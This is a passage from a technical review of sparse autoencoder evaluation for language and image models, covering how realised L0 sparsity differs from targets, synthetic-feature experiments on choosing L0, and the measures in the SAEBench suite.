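BatchTopK's realised sparsity isn't always so close to *k*. In tests on artificial data, Choi and colleagues tried *k* = 60, 90 and 120 and reported the best result for each condition. The average numbers of active latents for BatchTopK included 71, 75 and 77, all at least 11 away from any *k* they tried. Exact batch selection would normally have given an average equal to *k*, so these figures suggest that a fixed threshold kept a different number of latents active. Small batches may partly explain the difference, because they make the cutoff noisier. These runs used batches of 128 inputs, compared with 4,096 tokens for the language models.

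### Unequal dictionaries in the same comparison

Bussmann and colleagues objected that the JumpReLU evaluation had compared SAEs of significantly different sparsity, but they did not say how large the differences were or which design benefited.

Their experiments reduced the problem but did not remove it. Their appendix lists the tuned JumpReLU penalties and the target sparsities, but not the average sparsities that resulted. When they compared dictionaries of different widths at an L0 of exactly 32, they left JumpReLU out because they could not fix its L0.

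Choi and colleagues state that, for ReLU and ConSDL, they considered settings that gave an L0 within 15% of the target. For a target of 64, this allows about 54 to 74, so two dictionaries labelled 64 can differ in L0 by a third. A few published averages are slightly outside the range, such as ConSDL's 75 on Pythia-160M.

They chose the setting within the range that had the best combination of consistency between training runs and share of usable latents. Penalty-trained methods are therefore selected from several sparsities near the target, whereas TopK is tested only at the target. This selection could favour the penalty-trained methods even if the average mismatch were zero.

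The effect on reconstruction is probably small, but so are many of the differences between designs. With 12,288 latents on Pythia-160M, TopK explained 92% of the variance in the activations at an L0 of 32, 94% at 64 and 96% at 128. Each doubling of L0 added about two percentage points, so a 15% higher L0 would add about 0.4. BatchTopK matched TopK's three scores to the nearest percentage point, so a mismatch of that size could decide which of the two appeared better.

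Mismatches also appear in downstream tests. In a sparse-probing comparison on Pythia-160M with a target L0 of 128, ConSDL had an L0 of 110 and the ReLU SAE had 130. One-latent probes averaged an AUROC of 0.73 on ConSDL and 0.70 on the ReLU SAE. The difference in sparsity could explain some of that gap, but the direction of its effect is hard to predict because a probe that reads one latent does not necessarily benefit from more active latents.

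### Variation between inputs

Bussmann and colleagues found that the number of active latents per token under BatchTopK ranged from one to more than 80, and that start-of-text tokens formed a separate peak at the low end.

If a dictionary averaged 32 active latents per token and each latent switched on independently of the others, the standard deviation of the count would be at most √32, or about 5.7, and nearly all tokens would have between 15 and 49 active latents. The range under BatchTopK is much wider, which suggests that latents tend to be active together on some tokens and inactive together on others. Bussmann's team took the variation as evidence that inputs need different numbers of latents, but part of it could come from differences in the size of the activations.

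According to Lubana and colleagues, TopK also sets a penalty weight in effect, but a separate one for each input. It therefore fixes the number of active latents and lets the penalty vary between inputs, while BatchTopK fixes the penalty within a batch and lets the number vary. Two dictionaries with the same average number of active latents can have very different codes for the same input.

Dictionaries with the same average sparsity over a corpus can differ in sparsity on the tokens a test uses. For example, TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries could both average 40 active latents per token over a large corpus. If a probe reads only the last token of each email, BatchTopK might average 15 on those tokens while TopK still has 40. To match the dictionaries' sparsity for this test, researchers would have to count active latents on the tokens the probe reads.

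Even when an SAE activates a suitable number of latents for each input, individual latents can still activate incorrectly. *Sparse but Wrong* found that a BatchTopK SAE can be too sparse and too dense at the same time, because its single threshold may be too high for some latents and too low for others.

Many downstream tests also combine several codes into one. Zhang and colleagues encoded each patch of an image with 32 active latents, then took each latent's highest value across all the patches. The combined vector for two patches has 32 non-zero entries if they share all their active latents and 64 if they share none. A dictionary that uses the same latents across an image therefore produces a sparser final vector than one that uses different latents for each patch, even if both have an L0 of 32 per patch. The same is true when a text classifier combines the codes of all the tokens in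 a document.

### Start-of-text and other special tokens

A start-of-text token with few active latents lowers the average number of active latents per token only slightly in long texts, but more in short ones. Bussmann's team trained on sequences of up to 128 tokens. If every sequence had 128 tokens, including a start token with one active latent, an overall average of 32 would mean an average of 32.24 on the other tokens. In 20-token texts, the overall average would fall to 30.7, even if the other tokens still averaged 32.24.

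A special token with many active latents can distort the average L0 much more than one with few, because L0 cannot fall below zero but can rise as high as the width of the dictionary. If the start token has 2,000 active latents and the other 127 tokens have 32 each, the average is about 47, although no token has an L0 of 47.

Whether this happens depends on the model and the dictionary. When Choi and colleagues compared how different training runs divided up a passage of text on Pythia-160M, they left out the first position because its activation was unusually large. A large activation can push many pre-activations over a fixed threshold. But a dictionary may also learn a direction for that activation, and one very strong latent could then be enough to represent it.

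Leaving out special tokens doesn't change the average L0 for TopK, but it can for BatchTopK, ReLU and JumpReLU. L0 figures for these three are not directly comparable if one team includes start tokens and another excludes them.

Image models have special tokens too. CLIP turns an image into 196 patch tokens and one class token, which represents the whole image. If a classifier reads only the class token, the average sparsity over all 197 tokens gives almost no information about the sparsity of the codes the classifier uses.

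### Data unlike the training data

The threshold of a BatchTopK dictionary is meant to give an average of *k* on data like its training data. On a different dataset *Q*, the average is

$$L0_Q = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[N(\theta)]$$

where *N*(θ) is again the number of pre-activations above the threshold. Nothing keeps this average at *k*. A language that was rare in the training data might produce weak pre-activations, few of which reach the threshold, while a dense legal contract might produce many strong ones. JumpReLU and ReLU dictionaries are open to the same shift. In the earlier example of the customer emails, dictionary A's L0 of 58 could have arisen this way, if its developers had set the threshold to average 40 on web text.

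Choi et al. and Zhang et al. measured L0 on data similar to their training data. Choi et al. trained and tested their language dictionaries on FineWeb, and both teams used ImageNet for images. Zhang et al. later applied a dictionary to photographs of birds and cars and to captioned images from the web. That dictionary used TopK, so its L0 stayed at 32 per patch. If they had used BatchTopK, the average of 32.12 measured on ImageNet might not have held for the new images.

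Some indirect evidence suggests that unfamiliar data changes the codes. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used a score derived from an SAE on GPT-2 to detect text with typing errors. At a typo level of 80%, one cutoff correctly identified all the corrupted samples and 70.3% of the ordinary ones. The score is not a count of active latents, so the result does not show whether L0 rose or fell, or by how much.

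*Sparsity as a Key* (2026) used a TopK SAE to detect images unlike those an image classifier was trained on. Very different images failed to activate the main latents for the familiar classes, while more similar ones activated a conflicting mixture of latents. Because TopK fixes the L0, the change was visible only in which latents were active. A stable L0 therefore does not guarantee that a dictionary works as well on new data as on old.

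Neither study gives the L0 of a fixed-threshold dictionary on chat, code or other languages. A team can measure it on its own test data with a single pass through the encoder and no labels.

### Changing the sparsity after training

If two dictionaries have different L0, an obvious way to match them is to change the number of active latents in one of them at test time. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) tested how well dictionaries work after this change and proposed HierarchicalTopK, a training method designed to make such changes safe.

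Ordinary TopK training minimises the error of a reconstruction from exactly *k* latents. HierarchicalTopK averages the error over many numbers of latents:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j \in J} \lVert x - \hat{x}_j \rVert_2^2$$

Here *x̂*ⱼ is the reconstruction from the *j* largest latents, and *J* is the set of sparsities included in training, for example every whole number from 1 to 128. The largest latent has to give the best reconstruction it can alone, the two largest have to do so together, and so on.

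The team trained one HierarchicalTopK SAE with sparsities up to 128, and separate TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at 32, 64 and 128. All had 65,536 latents and were trained on Gemma 2 2B activations from 1 billion tokens of web text. The team tested each SAE at many values of L0, including values it wasn't trained for. At L0 values up to 128, the HierarchicalTopK SAE reconstructed activations as well as the others or better, even at the sparsities the others were trained for.

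Reducing the L0 of an ordinary dictionary worked less well. A TopK SAE trained at 128 learns to reconstruct an activation from 128 latents together, and its training does not require the 32 strongest to reconstruct it alone. Lowering L0 can also leave part of the dictionary almost unused. As Balagansky and colleagues lowered L0 from 128, the number of latents active less than once in 100,000 tokens grew faster in the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs than in the HierarchicalTopK one.

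BatchTopK handled increases in L0 better, and its reconstructions kept improving as L0 rose from 128 to 512. The team attributed this to its training, in which some inputs already had more than *k* active latents.

In a separate test, Balagansky's team kept the L0 at 64 and changed only the selection rule. Replacing TopK selection with a fixed threshold lowered the variance explained by the TopK-trained SAE from 0.8577 to 0.8511 and raised that of the BatchTopK SAE by 0.0013. These small changes are more encouraging than the informal test by BatchTopK's developers, in which mixing the rules performed badly. Balagansky's team chose the threshold so that the average L0 still matched *k*.

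Cutting a dense dictionary down to match a sparse one makes the comparison unfair to the dense one. It might lose because its directions are worse or because it was not trained for that sparsity. The evidence comes from one language model and one text corpus, and covers reconstruction and automated ratings of interpretability. The change could have a larger or smaller effect on probing or steering.

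### Comparing dictionaries at equal sparsity

In the customer email example, dictionary A had an L0 of 58 and an accuracy of 91%, while dictionary B had an L0 of 40 and an accuracy of 90%. The team can correct for the difference in L0 in several ways.

One option is to raise A's threshold until A also averages 40 active latents on emails. This takes little compute and leaves A's directions unchanged, but it may move A away from the sparsity it was trained at. Calibrating the threshold on emails gives the two dictionaries equal L0 in this test, while calibrating it on web text shows how A would perform without adjustment for emails. Recalibrating for every dataset keeps the average L0 constant but means using a slightly different encoder each time.

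Alternatively, the team could train a second version of A with a lower L0 and interpolate between the two. Suppose the new version has an L0 of 30 and an accuracy of 89.8%. At an L0 of 40, linear interpolation gives 90.2% and interpolation on a logarithmic scale gives 90.3%, so A's lead shrinks from one point to 0.2 or 0.3. This method evaluates each dictionary at the sparsity it was trained for, but it relies on the score changing smoothly between the two points.

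Interpolating between scores measured at different L0 values is not always accurate. Choi and colleagues measured how closely the directions from separate training runs matched, on a scale where 1 means identical directions. For TopK with 12,288 latents on CLIP, the score was 0.48 at an L0 of 32, 0.60 at 64 and 0.56 at 128. Interpolating between the scores at 32 and 128 would have predicted about 0.51 or 0.52 at 64, well below the measured 0.60.

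The most informative option is to train each design at several sparsities and compare the whole curves over the same range of L0. This can reveal that the better design depends on the sparsity. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU at all three sparsities they tested. But when they put the reconstructions back into the language model, BatchTopK harmed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at the lowest L0, 16.

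Rankings can change even more sharply on other measures, such as how well dictionary directions match between training runs. On GPT-2 Small with 12,288 latents, TopK dictionaries scored 0.80 and ReLU dictionaries 0.42 at a sparsity target of 32, but at a target of 128 ReLU led by 0.84 to 0.69. The ReLU dictionaries at the lower target had more than 7,000 dead latents on average, which probably accounts for much of their low score.

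Whole curves take a lot of compute, because even three sparsity levels with three random starts each require nine training runs per design. HierarchicalTopK could provide a curve from a single run, with the same directions at every L0. But it also changes the training objective, so its curve can't replace those of ordinary TopK or BatchTopK dictionaries. None of these methods equalises the spread of L0 across inputs, so the team still has to measure that separately.

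### What to report with an L0 figure

Researchers should report L0 as an average measured on the evaluation data, with a measure of spread such as the 10th and 90th percentiles. They should also name the dataset, say which tokens they excluded, and state whether the codes came from TopK, batch selection or a fixed threshold. If the test uses only certain tokens or combines codes across a document, they should also give the L0 of the codes that the classifier receives.

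A dictionary's L0 can also depend on the encoding method, so reports should state which method was used. Choi and colleagues took ReLU SAEs trained on artificial data, kept the dictionaries fixed, and replaced the encoders with 50 optimisation steps per input. The L0 rose from 62.5 to 92.8 in one case and fell from 113 to 69.6 in another.

A full description of dictionary A's sparsity might be "average L0 of 58, with 80% of tokens between 14 and 121, on 2 million tokens of customer email, excluding start-of-text tokens, using a fixed threshold calibrated on web text". Another team could then repeat the count and see how well dictionary B matches it.

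## Synthetic data with known features and the cost of the wrong sparsity

Comparing two dictionaries at the same L0 is fair only if both can work well at that value. *Sparse but Wrong*, by David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, gives evidence against developers' usual assumption that any reasonably low L0 is as valid as another. SAEs trained at the wrong L0 learned the wrong directions, and reconstruction error could hide the problem. The clearest evidence comes from experiments on artificial activations, where the true features were known in advance.

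### Activations built from known features

Nobody has a list of the features in a language model. If a latent is active on both poetry and recipes, the dictionary may have mixed two features, or the model may really use one feature for both. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by making the activations themselves. They choose some directions, decide at random which are active in each sample, give each active feature a size, and add the results:

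$$x = \sum_i m_i f_i$$

Here *f*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and *m*ᵢ is its size, which is zero when the feature is inactive. The SAE trains on *x* alone. The researchers then compare its dictionary directions with the true ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Researchers who generate synthetic data also know the true L0, the average number of features active in a sample, and can build a ground-truth dictionary by hand, with one latent for each true direction, to score alongside the trained ones. Synthetic data are built to satisfy the assumption behind SAEs that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, so a design that fails on them probably has a real weakness, but one that succeeds may still fail on a language model.

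### Five features and a slightly small allowance

The first experiment in *Sparse but Wrong* has five orthogonal features in a 20-dimensional space. Each is active on 40% of samples, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature, *f*₀, has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE trained at an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then lowered the L0 to 1.8. (BatchTopK allows a fractional L0 because it sets the average over the batch.) They started this SAE from the correct dictionary, so any error had to come from training. The latents for the other four features each gained a component of *f*₀, but not of each other. When they changed the correlation to −0.4, each of those latents gained a negative component of *f*₀ instead. With no correlation, there was no mixing. Lowering the L0 further made the mixing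 worse, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features.

Negative components could be common in language models, because most pairs of topics rarely appear together. One example is a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component for Harry Potter.

### Why a small allowance rewards mixing

Suppose an input contains two features, both of size 1, and the SAE can use only one latent. With the correct dictionary, the latent for *f*₁ reconstructs *f*₁ and misses *f*₂, for a squared error of 1. A latent pointing halfway between the two features reconstructs both with no error. On an input that contains *f*₁ alone, the halfway latent has an error of 0.5 and the correct one has none. The halfway latent therefore has the lower average error if the features appear together more than half as often as *f*₁ appears alone.

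A slight tilt pays off far more often than a halfway one. Let latent *i* point along *f*ᵢ with a small added component ε of another feature, *f*ⱼ. When latent *i* is active, the effect on the squared error depends on what happens to *f*ⱼ:

- If *f*ⱼ is active but its own latent misses the cut, the tilt recovers part of it, and the error falls by about 2ε*m*ᵢ*m*ⱼ.
- If *f*ⱼ and its latent are both active, the tilt adds an unwanted component, and the error rises by about ε²(*m*ᵢ² + *m*ⱼ²).
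- If *f*ⱼ is absent, the error rises by about ε²*m*ᵢ².

When both sizes are 1 and ε is 0.01, the gain is 0.02 and the losses are 0.0002 and 0.0001. The gain shrinks in proportion to ε and the losses in proportion to ε², so a small enough tilt lowers the average error, no matter how rarely the first case occurs.

*Sparse but Wrong* formalises this in two theorems. The first concerns two orthogonal features and an SAE that may use only one latent per input. If the features sometimes occur together, the SAE with the lowest expected error mixes them. In the paper's example, *f*₁ appears alone on 40% of inputs and with *f*₂ on another 40%. The correct dictionary has an expected error of 0.4, and a latent that combines the features in the proportions 0.6 to 0.4 reduces this to 0.154.

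The second theorem covers TopK autoencoders with one latent for each feature, where the features are orthogonal and there can be any number of them. If some inputs have more than *K* active features, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error, so training that starts there will move away from it. Both theorems assume that the encoder and decoder use the same directions and that neither has a bias term.

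The condition in the second theorem implies that TopK remains under pressure to mix features even if a developer sets *K* to the true average number of active features, because many inputs will have more than that. BatchTopK can relieve this pressure by giving those inputs more latents.

The theorem does not fully explain the five-feature results. In its setting, a small positive tilt lowers the error whenever two features sometimes occur together, whatever their correlation. But the trained SAEs showed no mixing at zero correlation and negative mixing at negative correlation. The paper attributes the sign of the mixing to the correlation, but the quantity in its proof is positive in every case. The decoder's offset, which the theorem leaves out, may account for the difference. It can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so the latents only have to correct for departures from that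 average, and the sign of those departures follows the sign of the correlation.

### Fifty features and a misleading plot

The larger experiment has 50 features at right angles in 100 dimensions, with random positive and negative correlations. The most common feature is active on about a third of samples and the rarest on about a twentieth. The true L0 is 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents at L0 values of 5, 11 and 18.

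At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned every feature exactly. At 5, every latent mixed features, and the latents for the most common features were the worst. At 18, some latents mixed features but many were still correct. The damage also differed between low and high L0 in an earlier experiment with 20 features and a true L0 of 5, described in the post *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*. Too low an L0 harmed the latents for common features most, and too high an L0 harmed those for rare ones. An L0 of 6 did slight damage, but at 8 most latents were wrong. When the SAE can activate more latents than it needs, several different dictionaries can reconstruct the data perfectly, so the loss does not favour the correct one.

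The pair then measured reconstruction at an L0 of 5 on 100,000 new samples. The trained SAE, with its mixed latents, had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the ground-truth dictionary at the same L0.

The second figure can be checked using a companion post, *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, which gives the features an average size of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.15. With 11 features active and five latents allowed, the true dictionary leaves out about six features per sample. It leaves out the weaker ones, whose average squared size is about 0.8, so the error should be about 4.8. The trained SAE has a lower error because it uses correlations to estimate the features it has no room for.

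Developers commonly judge a new design by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the lower curve. In this experiment, they would have rejected the true dictionary at L0 values below 11, because the trained SAEs had lower error there. The trained SAEs had lower error even at an L0 of 1, where their latents bore almost no relation to the features.

Running the true dictionary at less than half its natural L0 puts it at a disadvantage, since the HierarchicalTopK experiments showed that ordinary dictionaries reconstruct worse when their L0 is lowered after training. A developer who had found a language model's true directions would face the same disadvantage, because published plots compare dictionaries at fixed values of L0, often low ones. In the toy data, the plot is misleading only below the true L0.

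An SAE trained at the wrong L0 does not always recover when the L0 is corrected late in training. In another experiment on the fifty-feature data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gradually lowered the L0 from 20 to 11, and the SAE learned the correct features. When they raised it from 2 to 11 instead, many latents were still wrong at the end of training.

Training at two sparsities at once may help an SAE recover the true features. *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* reports training an SAE on the twenty-feature data, where the true L0 is 5, using the sum of its reconstruction errors at L0 values of 4 and 8. Some mixing remained when the two errors had equal weight, but the SAE recovered every feature when the error at 8 had 20 times the weight of the error at 4. HierarchicalTopK also sums errors over many sparsities, but it weights them equally and includes very low ones, so it may not prevent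 mixing as well.

### A measure that needs no known features

On real activations, nobody can look up the true L0. *Sparse but Wrong* proposes a substitute, the average similarity between pairs of dictionary directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{m}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert$$

If many latents contain a little of the same feature, their directions overlap and *c*dec rises. For example, two latents that each contain 0.3 of a shared feature, and are otherwise at right angles, have a cosine similarity of 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. The paper proves that when the true features are at right angles, a dictionary in which at least two latents mix features this way has a higher *c*dec than an unmixed one. The proof assumes the mixing, so it does not establish that *c*dec is lowest at the true L0. On the fifty-feature data, *c*dec was lowest at the true L0 across five training runs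 at each L0. This roughly held when the features were put in only 40 dimensions, where they had to overlap.

JumpReLU SAEs followed the same pattern. They were also easier to set correctly, because a wide range of sparsity penalties gave an L0 close to 11.

The best L0 also depends on the dictionary's width. An SAE with 25 latents cannot represent all 50 features and should learn the 25 most common, of which an average of 7.6 are active at once. In the pair's tests, *c*dec was lowest near an L0 of 7.6, where the latents were cleanest, though still slightly mixed. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, had already found that SAEs merge correlated features when they have fewer latents than there are features, and they consider it almost certain that SAEs for language models are in this position. Comparing a narrow and a wide dictionary at the same L0 may therefore favour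 one of them.

### The search for a good L0 on Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso next trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on activations from two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, at a range of L0 values. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens, measured *c*dec, and ran sparse probes on more than 100 classification tasks. On both models, the probes performed best at an L0 of about 200, just above the range in which *c*dec climbed steeply.

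Most of the public SAEs whose L0 the pair could look up had an L0 below 100. They estimate that the best L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is between 200 and 250. If that is right, every dictionary in many published comparisons had too low an L0.

The probing result may also be explained by how often latents are active. Raising the L0 in training changes their directions, but it also makes them active on more inputs, so each may detect more examples of its concept. Either effect could improve a probe. To help separate the two, one could lower the threshold of an SAE trained at an L0 of 50 until its L0 averaged 200, then run the same probes.

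On layer 5 of Gemma, the *c*dec curve was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so the pair regard the measure as better at ruling out values that are clearly too low than at finding the best one. It also tracked probing results less closely at high L0. They recommend using it alongside downstream tests where these exist, and see the strongest case for it in fields such as biology and chemistry, where labelled probing tasks may not be available. The measure takes a lot of compute because it requires training SAEs at many sparsities. An automatic search during training worked well on toy data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

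A further comparison used BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs trained on 1 billion tokens from layer 12 of Gemma. At low L0, both had a high *c*dec and probed poorly. At high L0, JumpReLU did much better on the probes than BatchTopK, and its *c*dec rose much less. *c*dec was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU.

The pair attribute this to JumpReLU's separate, learned thresholds. They measured how strongly training activations lined up with each dictionary direction in the BatchTopK SAEs. A mixed direction overlaps a little with many unrelated inputs, so mixing should widen the spread of values around zero. The spread was wide at L0 values of 10 and 2,000 and much narrower at 200. At 750 it was narrower still, but a second group of large values appeared. They suspect that some latents became cleaner while others became more mixed, because one shared threshold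 cannot suit them all. This is plausible, but the two designs also had different losses and learning rates, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the thresholds.

### SynthSAEBench

Fifty features are few enough to inspect one by one, but a language model probably has far more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a much larger artificial dataset as a standard test. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with a true L0 of 34. A few features are common and most are rare. The features overlap, and the cosine similarity between each one and its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

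Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees. Each tree has a root and three levels below it, and every feature above the lowest level has four children. A child can be active only when its parent is, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and only one child of each parent can be active at a time. A child's size also rises and falls with its parent's.

The correlations come from 25 new random numbers drawn for each sample. Each number makes many features more likely to be active and many others less likely. The program adds separate noise for each feature and activates the feature if the total passes a threshold that depends on how common the feature should be. It then applies the rules of the family trees.

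Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect SAEs for language models to be too narrow as well. They score recovery in three ways:

- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature so as to make the total similarity as high as possible, then averages the cosine similarity of the pairs.
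- Uniqueness is the number of different features that latents match best, divided by the number of latents. If ten latents have only seven different best matches, it is 0.7.
- F1 treats each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature. It combines precision (the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is present) with recall (the share of the feature's appearances that the latent catches).

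These scores can disagree. A latent with exactly the right direction but too low a threshold would have a cosine similarity of 1 but poor precision.

The pair trained five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five runs at each. For ReLU and JumpReLU, they used a controller that adjusted the sparsity penalty during training until the L0 reached its target, which removes most of the mismatch between nominal and realised sparsity. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 but poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly, so reconstruction can be a misleading guide to recovery even when the L0 is close to the true value.

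No SAE design fully recovered the features. The best F1 was about 0.88, while ordinary supervised probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The probes had a large advantage because they were trained on labels and had a threshold tuned for each feature, but their score shows that the activations contain the information the SAEs missed.

A higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision. The best L0 may therefore depend on what the dictionary is used for, since false alarms that might be acceptable in a monitor for dangerous requests would spoil a study of what a latent means. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* used the same synthetic data to check whether benchmark scores reflect true quality.

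### Equal L0, unequal dictionaries

*From States to Dynamics* (2026) compared eight kinds of dictionary on OthelloGPT, a small model trained on the board game Othello. At the dictionaries' default settings, average L0 ranged from 32.5 to 1,808. With L0 matched, an F1 score for reconstruction still ranged from 0.464 to 0.938.

Setting the L0 to the true value does not guarantee recovery either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 features in only 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave four SAE designs the correct width and L0. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity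 above 0.8.

This is surprising, because the number of active features varied between samples, which should have favoured BatchTopK. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. When they made a few features common and most rare, TopK's recovery fell to 43%, and the others recovered between 7% and 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

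A sparsity penalty can also produce a very wrong L0 even when reconstruction is excellent. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 ReLU SAEs on data with 256 features. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but none of the SAEs recovered all the features, and their codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. In one setting, the average sample contained eight features but activated about 123 latents. Compared with the next strongest penalty, the strongest made the latents' values smaller but left slightly more latents active.

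In the customer email example, if the best L0 for that language model and width were near 200, dictionaries A (at 58) and B (at 40) would both be too sparse, and A's one-point lead might only mean that A was closer to the best value. Raising A's threshold until its L0 also averaged 40 would equalise the counts but leave the mixing in both dictionaries. If the two designs have different best values, as BatchTopK and JumpReLU seemed to on Gemma, any single L0 may favour one of them. The team would learn more by comparing the designs both at equal L0 and at each one's best L0, choosing the best values on separate data.

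### Which toy assumptions hold in language models

The toy features are active far more often than most latents in a language model's SAE. In the fifty-feature data, even the rarest feature is active on about 5% of samples, whereas in a dictionary of 32,768 latents with an L0 of 200, the average latent is active on about 0.6% of tokens. A typical pair of features in a language model is therefore active together less often, so there is less incentive to mix them. But a language model also has far more pairs, and some features, such as the members of a family tree, are active together very often.

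A true L0 is also harder to define outside the toy data. A language model may have very many features, many of them rare or only weakly active, so the number active on a token depends on how weakly a feature can activate and still count. A commenter on *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* raised the possibility of nearly infinite features. The reply was that width and L0 are separate problems, and that the number of features active on any one input is still, hopefully, small. No experiment has confirmed this for a language model. Some features may also not be single directions, a case that *Sparse but Wrong* does not cover.

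Training for too few steps can cause apparent failures on synthetic data that disappear with longer training. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy network with as many dimensions as features, so each feature should have had its own direction. In the sparsest setting, about 82% of the features appeared to share directions after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000. Training includes few examples of rare features, which may also account for some of the rare features that Korznikov's SAEs missed. The rarest were active on about three samples in a million.

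The language-model results support the central warning, since probing was worse at low L0 on both Gemma and Llama. However, they cover only BatchTopK and JumpReLU, on a few layers of two small models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expected TopK to behave like BatchTopK and did not test it separately. That expectation is doubtful because Korznikov and colleagues found that, at the same L0, TopK recovered nearly every feature and BatchTopK almost none.

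## Benchmark sweeps on language models and how reliable their scores are

Developers rely on benchmark scores to evaluate dictionaries trained on real language models. The most widely used suite is SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. They trained more than 200 SAEs and scored them on eight measures at many levels of sparsity. The best design depended on the L0 at which they compared the SAEs. In 2026, researchers tested these scores and found that several are too noisy, or too loosely related to quality, to show whether the small differences that developers often report are real.

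### What SAEBench measures

The suite covers seven SAE designs: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka with BatchTopK selection, Gated and p-annealing. Gated SAEs determine separately whether a latent is active and how large its value is. P-annealing SAEs use a sparsity penalty that moves closer to a count of active latents during training.

Karvonen and colleagues trained each design with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and of Pythia-160M. They aimed for L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. Designs trained with a penalty could miss these targets, and the L0 values in the results run from 20 to 1,000. They trained all the SAEs on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. The tests leave out start-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens, which avoids the distortions these can cause.

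The eight measures include loss recovered and automated interpretability, in which a language model describes a latent from passages that activate it, and a second model uses the description to predict which of 14 other passages activate it. A test of feature absorption looks for latents with arbitrary gaps, such as a latent for words starting with S that stays off for a few of them because more specific latents activate instead. An unlearning test suppresses latents that respond to dangerous biology, then checks whether the model gets worse only at biology questions.

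The remaining four are sparse probing, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP).

Sparse probing uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, such as identifying a person's profession from a biography. The software averages the codes of all the tokens in each text and selects the latents whose average values differ most between the two classes. It then fits a logistic regression to those latents and measures its accuracy on held-out texts. The main results use a single latent.

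RAVEL edits facts about cities and Nobel Prize winners. To change Paris's country to Japan, the software encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" and trains a mask that, for each latent, either keeps the value from Paris or copies the one from Tokyo. It decodes the mixed code and replaces the language model's activation for Paris with the result. The model then completes some prompts. The RAVEL score is the average of a cause score, which measures how often the targeted fact changes, and an isolation score, which measures how often other facts stay the same. A more flexible method that learns its own directions for the edit scored 0.87, which gives a rough idea of what is achievable.

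SCR begins with a classifier trained on misleading data. For example, the training set might contain only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier can use gender as well as profession. A second probe, trained to predict gender, identifies the latents that contribute most to that prediction. The software sets a fixed number of them to zero, 20 in the main results, and tests the original classifier on a balanced set that includes female professors and male nurses. The score is

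$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{edited}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

Here *A*biased is the classifier's accuracy before the edit, *A*edited is its accuracy afterwards, and *A*ideal is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If these were 65%, 75% and 90%, the score would be 10/25, or 0.4.

TPP trains one probe for each of several classes, such as accountants, architects and dentists. For each class, the software finds the latents that contribute most to its probe, sets them to zero, and measures how much accuracy every probe loses. The score is the loss for the matching probe minus the average loss for the others. If removing the accountant latents costs the accountant probe 12 points and the other probes 2 points on average, the result is 0.10. (The formula printed in the SAEBench paper has the opposite sign, which would make good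 scores negative.)

RAVEL tests control because it is scored on the language model's output after the edit. SCR and TPP also edit activations, but they are scored with a probe, so a good score does not establish that the edit would change the model's behaviour.

### How the ranking changes with L0

The next table gives the main pattern for the dictionaries with 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B.

| Measure | Where scores tend to be best | Leading designs |
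|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | High L0 | BatchTopK below 100, then little difference between most designs up to 500 |
| Automated interpretability | Low L0 | No clear leader |
| One-latent probing | Moderate L0 for some designs | Matryoshka from 40 to 200, ReLU above 200 |
| RAVEL | Above 400 | Matryoshka from 40 to 200 |
| SCR | Moderate L0 | Matryoshka from 40 to 200 |
| TPP | Above 400 | Matryoshka from 40 to 200 |

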